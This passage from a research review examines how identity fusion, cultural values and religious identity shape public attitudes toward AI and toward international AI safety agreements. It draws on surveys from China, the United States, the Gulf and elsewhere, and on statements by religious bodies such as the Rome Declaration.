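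Most of these studies asked people what they would be willing to do and measured fusion at the same time. Varmann and colleagues expect studies that follow people over time to find a weaker relationship. The most common questions concern defence, such as "Hurting other people is acceptable if it means protecting my group". People who agree may be ready to fight when their group is in danger and still be friendly to outsiders who pose no danger.

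### Fusion as a secure base

Swann and colleagues accept that fusion leads to violence mainly when people believe outsiders threaten the group. In one experiment they describe, strongly fused people felt warmer than others toward an out-group unless the researchers had first presented it as a threat.

Jack Klein and Brock Bastian developed this idea into the fusion-secure base hypothesis in 2023. They borrowed the term "secure base" from attachment research, in which children who can rely on a parent feel safer exploring. A fused group can give its members a similar sense of safety, which makes them more confident about approaching outsiders, or fighting them if they seem dangerous. The hypothesis predicts that fused people will do whatever they think benefits the group most, whether that is cooperation or conflict.

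Klein, Bastian and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis in surveys, reported in *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate*. The first covered 816 people in the Bangsamoro region of the Philippines, where the mostly Muslim Moro, Christian settlers and the indigenous Lumad have a history of conflict. Participants used the circles to describe their ties to their religion, regional group and political party. They also rated their warmth toward each rival group from 0 to 100 and their trust in its members from 1 to 7.

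The table shows fused people's trust in the other group minus the trust of people who were not fused, calculated from the published coefficients. "Colder" and "warmer" mean one standard deviation below and above the average view of that group.

| Groups | Difference with a colder view | Difference with a warmer view |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims and Christians | −0.20 | +0.50 |
| Lumad and Christian settlers | −0.45 | +0.95 |
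| Moro and Christian settlers | −0.08 | +1.16 |
| Moro and Lumad | −0.33 | +0.85 |
| Supporters of two rival parties | +0.56 | +1.02 |

In every pair, fusion was associated with noticeably more trust among people with a warmer view. Among people with a colder view, it was associated with about the same trust or less, except among party supporters. Even the colder views were not very hostile. A view one standard deviation below average was still 42 out of 100 in the pair with the lowest average warmth and 49 in the pair with the highest.

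Klein and colleagues had treated their prediction about warmth as exploratory. Their main registered prediction was that fusion would increase trust when people saw little threat, but answers to direct questions about threat made a significant difference in only two of the five pairs. The registration is also dated 29 August 2022, when the two months of fieldwork were nearly over. The attempt to repeat the finding elsewhere is therefore especially important.

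### A worked example

The second survey asked 1,576 people in Pakistan, Uganda, Tanzania and Gambia about their own religious group and another one. They completed three statements from the verbal fusion scale, described their view of the other group, and said how much they agreed that they were willing to work with it, from 1 to 7. The analysis used this equation:

cooperation = a + b(fusion) + c(view of outsiders) + d(fusion × view)

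Fusion and view of the outsiders are both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Klein and colleagues estimated a, the willingness of someone who is average on both, at 5.22. They estimated b, the effect of fusion for someone with an average view, at 0.09, and c, the effect of the view for someone with average fusion, at 0.85. They estimated d, the change in the effect of fusion for each standard deviation the view improves, at 0.10.

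For someone with average fusion whose view of the other group is one standard deviation better than average, the model predicts a willingness of 5.22 + 0.85 = 6.07. For someone with the same view who is one standard deviation more fused, it predicts 5.22 + 0.09 + 0.85 + 0.10 = 6.26, which is 0.19 points higher. If their view is instead one standard deviation worse than average, the predictions are 4.37 and 4.36, so fusion makes practically no difference.

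The effect of fusion is small even in the favourable case. For someone with average fusion, a view one standard deviation better adds 0.85 points, more than four times as much as fusion adds. The effect of fusion may be small partly because most participants were already strongly fused. Their average score was 6.06 out of 7, so a person one standard deviation above average is already at the top of the scale.

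The link between fusion and willingness to cooperate also depended on what people expected from cooperation. One standard deviation more fusion was associated with 0.18 points more willingness among people who thought their group would benefit, but had no clear effect among people who doubted it. The same increase in fusion was associated with 0.26 points more willingness among people who rejected the idea that the other group's gains were their own group's losses, and with no more willingness among people who accepted it. The link was similarly weaker among people who remembered past suffering caused by the other group, but not among people who said, when asked directly, that the group wanted to harm them.

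The interaction between fusion and the view of outsiders in the worked example is also fragile. It was no longer significant when Klein and colleagues added identification to the analysis. Fusion still mattered more when people expected benefits, but identification replaced fusion in the interactions with threat, past suffering and zero-sum thinking. Klein and colleagues suggest that fused people may be more alert to benefits and identified people more alert to dangers, but they call this speculative.

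Both surveys measured fusion, views and willingness to cooperate at one point in time, so they cannot show whether a favourable view leads fused people to cooperate or whether successful cooperation improves their view. Liking a group and being willing to work with it may also be partly the same thing. All of the groups lived in the same country as their rivals, which gave them two advantages that rival states lack: participants could know each other personally, and they shared a government.

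A newer Chinese study has the same limitation. *The "Bright Side" of Identity Fusion* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 609 young people from southern China and found that those more fused with the south were more willing to help northerners. Northerners and southerners share a nation and have little conflict, so the secure-base hypothesis should easily hold here.

### What fusion could mean for a rival's AI programme

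The theories lead to different expectations about how citizens would react to a joint AI safety standard with a rival country.

| Explanation | If people see the rival's AI programme as a danger | If people see the rival favourably and expect both countries to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion and threat | Fused citizens resist limits most and accept the greatest sacrifices to win | No clear prediction |
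| Secure base | Fused citizens defend their country and may resist limits | Fused citizens support the standard more than others do |
| Social identity theory | Strongly identified citizens resist the standard | Strongly identified citizens may still resist it if the rival gains more |
| View of the rival alone | Fused and other citizens resist equally | Fused and other citizens support it equally |

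The second column of predictions is the most useful for telling the theories apart. In the earlier example, where a standard benefits both countries but the rival more, someone who mainly wants to stay ahead should reject it. A fused citizen who cares about what their own country receives should accept it, unless the rival's larger gain looks like a loss for their country. Many people do see competition between AI powers that way. If Klein and colleagues' results applied to this competition, fusion would make little difference among those people, but the participants in that research were not describing a military rival.

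How fused people respond to AI also depends on where they think the danger comes from. A fused American who fears that China will use AI against the United States has a reason to want a faster American programme. One who fears that advanced AI could escape human control, whoever builds it, may think that mutual limits protect the country better. Fusion could also lead people to underestimate risks at home. Swann and colleagues cite a study in which people more fused with their country or religion were more willing to deny its wrongdoing, so people fused with their country might also play down an accident caused by its AI developers.

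### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured both people's fusion with their nation and their attitudes to a rival country's AI programme. Whether fusion makes people hostile to a rival's AI or more willing to cooperate on it is therefore untested.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot. Participants were randomly told that either an American or a Chinese company had made it, although everyone talked to the same OpenAI model. The chatbot argued against each person's opinion about government surveillance or social media, and it changed opinions by a similar amount under both labels. Before the conversation, people who believed it was Chinese had less trust in its good intentions, but no less trust in its competence.

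Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, a belief in the nation's greatness combined with sensitivity to criticism of it. People who scored high on this trait changed their opinions less whichever label they saw, although the researchers had expected them to resist the Chinese chatbot in particular. This result does not support the idea that strong national feeling makes people reject a rival's AI. But collective narcissism is different from fusion. The researchers also introduced the chatbot as a useful new product, so the study provides little evidence about how people would react to a rival's military AI or to an agreement limiting both countries.

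Interviews can show that people connect AI with their nation, but not why. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, 17 of 20 Chinese interviewees preferred Chinese AI tools to American ones, and one called a local tool "ours". Calling it "ours" could express fusion, ordinary identification or just familiarity.

Researchers could run a direct test in the United States and China. They would first measure participants' fusion with the nation, identification, nationalism and views of the other country. A few weeks later, they would randomly assign participants to read about the other country's AI programme as either a military threat or a civilian project with published safety tests. They would also vary whether a proposed safety agreement benefited both countries equally or helped the rival more. Some participants would read the same descriptions about a friendly country, which would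 show whether the rivalry itself mattered. Participants would give their opinion of the agreement and could also divide real money between joint safety work and their own country's AI programme.

Such a study would have to be large. A rough calculation suggests that if the effect of fusion differed by 0.2 points between the two descriptions, about as much as it differed between favourable and unfavourable views in the four-country survey, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 4,600 to also separate fusion from identification, because the two overlap so much.

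The secure-base hypothesis would apply to AI rivalry if fused citizens supported the agreement less than others did after reading about a military threat, and more than others did after reading about a civilian project. If everyone reacted to the descriptions in the same way, people's view of the rival would be enough to explain their answers. If identification predicted the reactions as well as fusion did, there would be little reason to use a separate theory of fusion to explain attitudes to AI.

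## Cultural values and why AI seems riskier in some countries than in others

Americans and Chinese people feel differently about AI even when nobody mentions the rival country. In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online poll of 5,000 people in five countries, 54 percent of Chinese respondents said they embraced the growing use of AI, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Many researchers attribute such gaps to cultural values. Unlike identity fusion, these values could affect people's answers even when they aren't thinking about their nation.

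Countries rank differently when the question is about danger. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* covers 33 markets and gives the share of young people (Generation Z) who called the dangers of AI a "very serious" global problem in mid-2025. The table shows percentages for the countries in both polls.

| Country | Embrace growing AI use (Edelman) | Reject it (Edelman) | Employees who use AI at least weekly at work (Edelman) | Young people who call the dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) |
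|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 54 | 10 | 60 | 13 |
| Brazil | 35 | 24 | 61 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 46 | 37 | 30 |
| United States | 17 | 49 | 37 | 40 |
| Germany | 16 | 42 | 38 | 24 |

Few people in Germany or the United States embrace AI, but young Americans are much more likely than young Germans to call its dangers very serious. Young Brazilians and young Germans are about equally worried, although Brazilians in general are twice as likely as Germans to embrace AI. These findings come from two polls that covered different age groups, but they suggest that disliking AI and fearing it are partly separate attitudes.

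GlobeScan's full list also fits poorly with the idea that the West is worried about AI and the East is hopeful. India and the United States tie for first at 40 percent, just ahead of Indonesia and South Africa at 39. Italy ties with China, and Japan and Thailand are lowest at 12.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that people across 25 countries are on balance more concerned than excited about AI. A survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries for the consulting firm KPMG found that favourable attitudes are more common in emerging economies. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025), Kiss and Rosa-García used the KPMG data to try to explain this difference.

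### How values could shape a sense of danger

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk in 1982. They argued that people choose which dangers to worry about partly according to how they think society should be organized. A danger usually implies that somebody is to blame and that somebody else should take charge. People take the danger more seriously when the implied remedy suits their idea of a good society, and they trust experts who seem to share that idea.

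Douglas and Wildavsky described social life along two dimensions. "Grid" is how far rank and rules decide what a person may do, and "group" is how tightly people are bound to a collective. Combining high and low values of each gives four outlooks, which would lead to different reactions if, say, hiring software rejected qualified applicants:

- An egalitarian, who wants fewer differences in wealth and power, would suspect discrimination and want limits on the company.
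- An individualist, who wants people to look after themselves without interference, would worry more about the government stopping a useful product.
- Someone who values hierarchy would want qualified authorities to inspect the software.
- A fatalist would expect the software to stay in use whatever anyone did.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues later turned the two dimensions into survey scales and connected them to identity. In their account, people who share an outlook form a group, and members resist information that would set them apart from the group. The theory therefore mainly concerns divisions within a country. It can explain why China is more optimistic about AI than Germany only with the added assumption that the mix of outlooks differs between countries.

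### A test among Americans

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested the theory using surveys from spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme. Nearly all the students had worked in computing or another technical field, so the researchers treated them as the expert group.

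The survey measured four values with four statements each: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. Respondents also said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". The researchers fitted a model in which values and background affect perceived benefit, and all three affect support for using and governing AI.

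The values mattered most for governance. The full model explained 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation, but only 8 percent without the effects of the four values. The share for careful management fell from 24 to 9 percent. Removing the effects of perceived benefit instead changed little, leaving 19 percent for regulation and 22 percent for management. However, perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI, and about half of the combined effect of values and background on that support was indirect, through perceived benefit.

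Thinking AI is useful and wanting rules for it are largely separate opinions. The experts were 1.17 points more supportive of AI use than the public on a five-point scale, but the two groups supported government regulation almost equally. Older and more conservative Americans were less supportive of both AI and its regulation.

The direction of the effects fits the theory less well. As expected, individualists were more supportive of AI and people sceptical of technology were less supportive. But egalitarians and risk-averse people, who tend to be wary of new technologies, were also more supportive. Egalitarian members of the public even tended to favour AI weapons, while egalitarian experts tended to oppose them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may expect automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, predicting which technologies will worry someone requires knowing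 both their values and what they think the technology does to society.

Two features of the questionnaire may have affected these results. The scale for scepticism about technology includes the statement "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", which is close to an opinion about AI. And agreeing with any statement about individualism or egalitarianism raised a respondent's score for that value, because statements worded the other way had worked poorly in pilot surveys. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore appear both individualist and egalitarian, and might also express support for AI. That could help explain why three different values all seemed to raise support. The main results changed little when the researchers dropped inattentive respondents, but attentive people can also tend to agree with whatever they read.

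### The East-West account

A common account attributes differences in attitudes toward AI to countries' cultural values. On this account, people in individualist Western societies see AI as a threat to privacy and personal autonomy, while people in collectivist Asian societies see it as a tool for shared goals.

The American finding that individualists liked AI more neither supports nor refutes the East-West account, because the two use "individualist" in different senses. Kahan's scale measures whether people think government should leave individuals alone, while comparisons between countries usually measure how far people define themselves apart from their family and community. A Dane can be individualist in the second sense and still want a large welfare state.

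*AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany. Participants read short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as diagnosing illnesses or supervising private life, and rated the risk, the benefit and their overall feeling. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 3.5 among the Chinese participants and 18.4 among the Germans. For benefit, the averages were 21.5 and 7.1. The gap was largest for overall feeling, which averaged 19.7 among the Chinese participants and −11.9 among the Germans.

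These averages fit the stereotype of cautious Germans, who saw more risk in AI than Chinese participants did, but Germans also gave risk less weight in their overall feeling about AI. Among Germans, the perceived benefit of a statement predicted overall feeling about twice as strongly as its perceived risk did (coefficients of 0.72 and −0.34), while among Chinese participants the two counted about equally (0.48 and −0.46).

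The study supports only very limited conclusions. The researchers recruited through friends and colleagues, and most participants had a university degree. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about a dozen people per country rated each statement. The two groups also did not differ significantly on a standard scale of general attitudes to AI, although samples this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure cultural values and used country as a stand-in for culture, so the gap could instead come from news coverage, income or trust in government. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the Chinese government may be why risk and benefit explained less of the Chinese answers.

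### Optimism and regulation among elite Chinese students

If, outside the United States too, perceived benefit has little to do with attitudes to governance, a public could be enthusiastic about AI and still want strict rules. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it.

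This optimism makes their answers seem more distinctively Chinese than they are. Corvino and Li compare them with answers to American polls from 2022 and 2023, some of which used slightly different questions.

| Opinion | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Support government regulation of AI | 85% | 55% to 82%, depending on the poll |
| Worry little or not at all about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |
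| Support a six-month pause in developing large AI systems | 35% | 51% to 61%, depending on the poll |

Americans were more willing to pause AI but less worried about its effects on their own lives. This may be because people think of a distant catastrophe when asked about a pause, but of their phone or their job when asked about daily life.

The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last when asked a nearly identical question, so the ranking is not evidence of a cultural difference. But on separate questions, only 17 percent of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, while 44 percent of Americans in a YouGov poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

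The students' answers also depended on the format of the question. When they ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These results are compatible, since a student can think that extinction is among the worst things AI might cause and also that nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause it.

Sixty-one percent of the students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation" between China and the United States. They may have disagreed because they support cooperation or because they expect AI to be unsafe in any case. Politics may also have affected the answers, since the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and support for regulation and cooperation matches the Chinese government's position. Corvino and Li acknowledge this problem and warn against applying the results to the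 rest of China.

### When the same answer means different things

For *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues surveyed 323 people from the Arab Gulf states and 316 from the United Kingdom in late 2023. Each participant judged two of four scenarios involving a cleaning robot or a smart car under more or less human control. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that the technology was risky and that it could bring positive changes.

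| Scenario | Risk, UK | Risk, Gulf | Positive change, UK | Positive change, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, human control | 2.60 | 3.42 | 4.17 | 4.66 |
| Cleaning robot, automatic | 2.63 | 3.35 | 4.66 | 4.85 |
| Smart car, human control | 4.44 | 4.06 | 3.68 | 4.47 |
| Smart car, automatic | 5.16 | 4.26 | 3.20 | 4.44 |

Gulf respondents rated the robots as riskier than British respondents did, and the cars as less risky. Whether AI seems riskier in Britain or the Gulf therefore depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. When a question is about AI in general, people in different countries may be picturing different kinds.

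British and Gulf respondents may also have used the rating scale differently. The British averages for risk range from 2.60 to 5.16, and the Gulf averages from 3.35 to 4.26. Perhaps Gulf respondents saw less difference between a robot and a car, or were more reluctant to express strong opinions. Rahman and colleagues found that both groups used the whole scale, but as a precaution they based their conclusions on comparisons within each group. In both groups, people who saw more risk also had more ethical concerns.

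Researchers call a questionnaire measurement invariant if people with the same attitude tend to give the same answer whichever group they belong to. A simple model shows how this can fail:

answer = starting point + sensitivity × attitude

The starting point is the answer someone with an average attitude gives. Sensitivity is how much the answer changes when the attitude strengthens by one unit. Suppose British and Gulf respondents hold identical views, rating the automatic robot's risk as −1 and the automatic car's as +1 on a hidden scale. If British respondents have a starting point of 3.9 and a sensitivity of 1.3, they will answer 2.6 for the robot and 5.2 for the car. If Gulf respondents have a starting point of 3.8 and a sensitivity of 0.45, they will answer 3.35 and 4.25.

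These numbers almost exactly match the published averages. Because it is always possible to choose numbers that fit so few averages, the match does not prove that the two groups agreed, but the averages alone cannot rule out that they did.

To test for invariance, researchers ask several questions about the same attitude. They check first whether the questions belong together in every country, then whether the sensitivities are equal, and finally whether the starting points are equal. If only the first two hold, they can compare how strongly attitudes are related in each country, but not the countries' averages. Rahman and colleagues asked only one question about risk in each scenario, and GlobeScan asked only one about danger, so neither could run this test.

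GlobeScan's results are especially open to doubt because they count only the strongest of four answers. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that American students chose the ends of a scale more often than Japanese and Chinese students, who were more likely to choose the middle. Part of the gap between the United States (40 percent) and Japan (12 percent) could come from this difference in how people answer surveys.

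Differences in how people answer surveys are a less convincing explanation for the gap between China and the United States in Edelman's poll. Chinese respondents were about as likely as Americans to neither embrace nor reject AI (36 percent versus 34 percent), so they were not unusually reluctant to take sides. A habit of agreeing with everything would also have made young Chinese more likely to call AI's dangers serious, but few of them did.

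### Income, experience and government

Trust in AI appears to have risen by 15 points in China in under three years while staying flat in the United States. Cultural values change slowly, so this suggests that something else also affects the gap between the two countries. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023) reported early that year that 72 percent of Chinese and 32 percent of Americans trusted AI, according to Edelman. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* (2025) put the figures at 87 and 32 percent by late 2025, though the two polls may not be fully comparable.

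Experience with AI is one possible explanation for the differences between countries. About 60 percent of employees in China and Brazil use AI at least weekly at work, compared with fewer than 40 percent in the three richer countries. But Chinese respondents are far more likely than Brazilians to embrace AI, even though employees in the two countries use it equally often. People who already like AI may also be quicker to start using it.

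Attitudes toward AI are more favourable in poorer countries, yet within countries richer people tend to view it more favourably. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found this in the United States, and Edelman (2025) found above-average trust among high earners worldwide. Low income by itself therefore does not seem to make people optimistic. Economic growth might, if people who have seen technology raise living standards expect AI to do the same. Edelman's results on grievance fit this idea. Among people with little sense of grievance against government, business and the rich, 50 percent were comfortable with companies using AI, compared with 29 percent of those with a strong sense of grievance. The samples may also exaggerate the difference between countries, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer and better educated than average.

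Kiss and Rosa-García examined a political explanation. They compared average attitudes in the 47 countries of the KPMG survey with each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower each attitude was for each additional point on the index.

| Attitude | Democracy alone | Also accounting for age, sex, education and national income | Also accounting for AI literacy instead | Accounting for all of these |
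|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 | −0.046 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.051 | −0.044 |

Before adjustment, a country five points more democratic than another has an acceptance score about 0.67 points lower, on a scale that Kiss and Rosa-García give as 1 to 7. After all the adjustments, the difference is 0.23 points. The remaining association is statistically significant for acceptance and trustworthiness but not for trust. It persists when China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt are excluded, so it does not depend only on a few authoritarian states. Democracy scores from 2017 give similar results, so the association is not merely a result of AI recently weakening democracies.

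The level of democracy also accounts for 35 to 40 percent of the more favourable attitudes in emerging economies. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people under less democratic governments get used to unexplained decisions, and so mind less when AI makes them. They did not measure this, and favourable coverage in state-controlled media or fear of criticizing an official priority would produce the same pattern.

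The adjustments also create problems. AI literacy, which covers people's knowledge of AI, their training, and how well they think they can use it, accounts for much of the difference between countries. But people who like AI may learn more about it, so adjusting for literacy could hide part of a real effect of democracy. Respondents who tend to give high ratings may overrate both their own skills and AI. With 11 explanatory variables and only 47 countries, small changes in the model could alter the results. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its comparison of national averages cannot show whether Chinese people who approve of their political system are the ones who accept AI.

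Kiss and Rosa-García also included an index of individualism and collectivism, but this did little to change the relation between democracy and attitudes to AI. Democracy still predicted acceptance and perceived trustworthiness. This is some evidence against the East-West account, although the index did not cover all 47 countries and describes nations rather than individuals.

A better study would measure values, income, use of AI and trust in government for each person in several countries, with questions that pass the test for invariance. None of the studies above did this. A better study would also have to measure other sources of values, such as religious belief, and use separate questions about using AI, regulating it and whether the rules should be national or international.

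## Religious identity and views of AI risk

People in the different countries compared in the previous section can share a religious identity. A devout Chilean and a devout American, for example, may share values that their secular neighbours do not. Religion could affect views of AI through doctrine, community membership, or ties to believers in other countries.

Religious doctrine could make some AI systems seem inherently wrong. Jews and Christians traditionally teach that God created humans in his image, and many Christians count intelligence as part of that likeness. A machine that appears to think may therefore seem to copy something only God can give. People may also feel that its makers are "playing God" by claiming powers humans should not have. Religions differ in these teachings, so if doctrine shapes these reactions, equally devout Buddhists and Christians should react differently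 to the same system.

Belonging to a religious community can influence even people who rarely think about doctrine. Social identity theory predicts that committed members will adopt what they take to be the group's view, which they can learn from its leaders, sermons and newspapers. If so, a congregation's opinion of AI should change when its leaders change their message, even if the doctrine stays the same.

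Religious ties across borders matter most for agreements between countries. Catholics in Ohio and Shanghai belong to the same church, which could make them seem less foreign to each other and common AI rules easier to accept. But religion can also strengthen national rivalry. An American who thinks being Christian is part of being truly American may distrust a Chinese AI programme more because China's ruling party is officially atheist.

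### Are religious people more afraid of AI?

Two surveys in *God or the Machine?* (2026) suggest that more religious people view AI more negatively. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. The second survey used more refined measures of religiosity and asked 411 religious Americans whether they saw AI as a threat. More religious respondents again had more negative attitudes. Because everyone in the American sample was religious, the second survey does not show how religious people's attitudes differ from those of atheists.

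The American survey also tested three possible mediators, which are steps that might connect religiosity to a fear of AI:

- Moral progressivism is, roughly, a readiness to revise traditional moral rules. If it explains the link, religious people may distrust AI because they are morally traditional, whatever they believe about God.
- Belief that God created humans in his image is the most specifically doctrinal of the three.
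- Aversion to playing God need not be religious at all. An atheist who thinks scientists should leave human embryos alone might object to human-like machines for the same reason.

The study suggests that social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may be among the factors that shape the link. The second is close to an aversion to playing God. If it is the main factor, asking people what they think humans should be allowed to alter would be a better, more direct way to find out who objects to AI than asking how religious they are.

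Other research, however, has found that more religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often. For the preprint *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September. Participants reported how often they asked a chatbot for moral advice, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more), how religious they were, and how often they prayed and attended services. Asking for moral advice was correlated with how often people prayed and attended services (.31 and .33) and, more weakly, with how religious they said they were (.21 and .27).

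These links are modest, but differences in age, education, income, social status and politics do not explain them. With those factors held constant, someone who scored three points higher on the seven-point scale of prayer and attendance scored about 0.9 points higher on asking chatbots for advice.

Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mostly because they seek moral advice more often in general. In the first survey, each extra point of religious practice was associated with 0.26 points more advice-seeking from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Each extra point of that advice-seeking was associated with 1.00 point more use of chatbots for moral advice. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.26, about 81 percent of the total link of 0.32. In the second survey, the share was 66 percent. Some of this may be due to respondents who tend to give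 high answers.

The same arithmetic can rule out a mediator. More religious participants were more likely to think morality is objective, but people who thought so did not ask chatbots for advice any more often. With the second step at zero, this belief explains almost none of the link between religion and asking chatbots for advice, however strongly religion predicts the belief. *God or the Machine?* likewise needed evidence for both steps before it could attribute a fear of AI to a religious belief.

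Religious people may also see chatbots as better moral authorities. This was the second most important path in both surveys, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the second survey, Zheng and colleagues found no clear link between religious practice and seeing AI as an authority after accounting for age, politics and the other background factors.

Experiments also suggest that religion can make people more open to AI. Duke University's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes eight experiments by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright. Actively thinking about God made participants more willing to accept AI recommendations on matters including films, dental treatments and romantic partners. Karataş and Cutright argue that thoughts of God remind people how fallible humans are, which weakens their preference for human advice. The experiments are better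 evidence of cause and effect than the surveys. But briefly thinking about God differs from living a religious life, and other studies using such reminders have had mixed results when repeated.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because someone can ask a chatbot how to end a quarrel with a sister and also fear what AI will do to society. The American survey of values in the previous section found that willingness to use AI and support for governing it are largely separate opinions. The findings still rule out the simple claim that religious people reject AI.

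There is less evidence about non-Christians. Fel and Kozak (2025) compared emotions toward AI among Christians, members of other religions and non-believers. Christians had moderate emotions that were slightly more positive than negative. Members of other religions had slightly stronger feelings of both kinds, and non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings. This is consistent with the Chilean result, since Christians could be mildly positive on average while the most devout are anxious. But the "other religions" group combines Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and others whose doctrines have little in common, so the comparison cannot show whether any particular teaching matters.

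Causation could also run from technology to religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports that religion has weakened more where people have more contact with automation, even after accounting for wealth and other technologies. It also reports an experiment that supports this explanation. If so, people who remain religious may on average have had less contact with automation, and unfamiliarity could explain some of their anxiety. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the American advice-seekers, who already used chatbots.

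None of these studies was designed to measure support for international AI agreements, so they provide some evidence about religious doctrine but almost none about ties across borders.

### What religious bodies ask for

Official statements show what religious leaders want their members to believe, but not whether members believe it. The Catholic Church has issued the most extensive series of such statements on AI. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis asked countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI.

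*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, starts from the doctrine that intelligence is an essential part of how God created humans in his image, and distinguishes human intelligence from what machines do. It also discusses some researchers' concern that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival, and repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on weapons that choose to kill without human control. For AI in general, it relies on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the lowest level able to handle a problem should do so. Responsibility therefore starts with individual users and families and extends up to governments and international organizations.

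Commonweal points out that news coverage focused on the note's call for oversight and regulation, although much of the text is about what a human being is. Catholics who learned of the note from the news may therefore have heard a familiar argument for regulation and little of the doctrine behind it.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical (a letter that carries a pope's teaching authority), *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he warned that AI could deepen inequality and concentrate power, and urged governments, technology leaders and society to act. The Vatican's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) announced that he had also approved a commission on AI drawn from several Vatican departments. The commission gives the Church a permanent place to work out its position,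 but creating it does not require any state to act.

The most detailed demands come from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, which the Vatican helped bring about but did not issue. The declaration followed a three-day meeting in July 2026. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports that the Vatican hosted the first two days near the papal summer residence at Castel Gandolfo, and that participants signed the declaration at Rome's city hall. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that about 200 people adopted it, including laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and senior clergy.

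The declaration makes three demands about AI safety. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, so that a machine never makes the final decision to launch. It asks governments, companies and international organizations to enable a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI through verification and evaluations. It also demands that companies not start, and governments not permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt the process.

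A government could act on the last demand by itself, but the treaty and the slowdown require rivals to cooperate. The declaration is easier to sign than a real agreement would be because it names no country and does not say who would inspect whom.

The statement is only partly religious. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) notes that the meeting presented itself as putting the encyclical into practice, and the text borrows Leo's phrase about an "unarmed and disarming peace". But its arguments are about nuclear war, cyber attacks, lost jobs and concentrated power, and an atheist could accept all of them.

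Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, used doctrine more directly. In a June 2023 resolution, they stated that "God alone has the power to create life" and called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They also said the new technologies offered unprecedented opportunities.

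It asks people to use discernment but does not propose a slowdown or an international agreement. Technology also worries Southern Baptists for reasons unrelated to safety. Baptist Press reports that the committee on resolutions at their 2026 meeting prioritized a resolution on the importance of gathering for church in person in a digital age.

In May 2025, two other American evangelicals, the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Donald Trump about AI. They favoured rapidly developing useful AI tools but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control.

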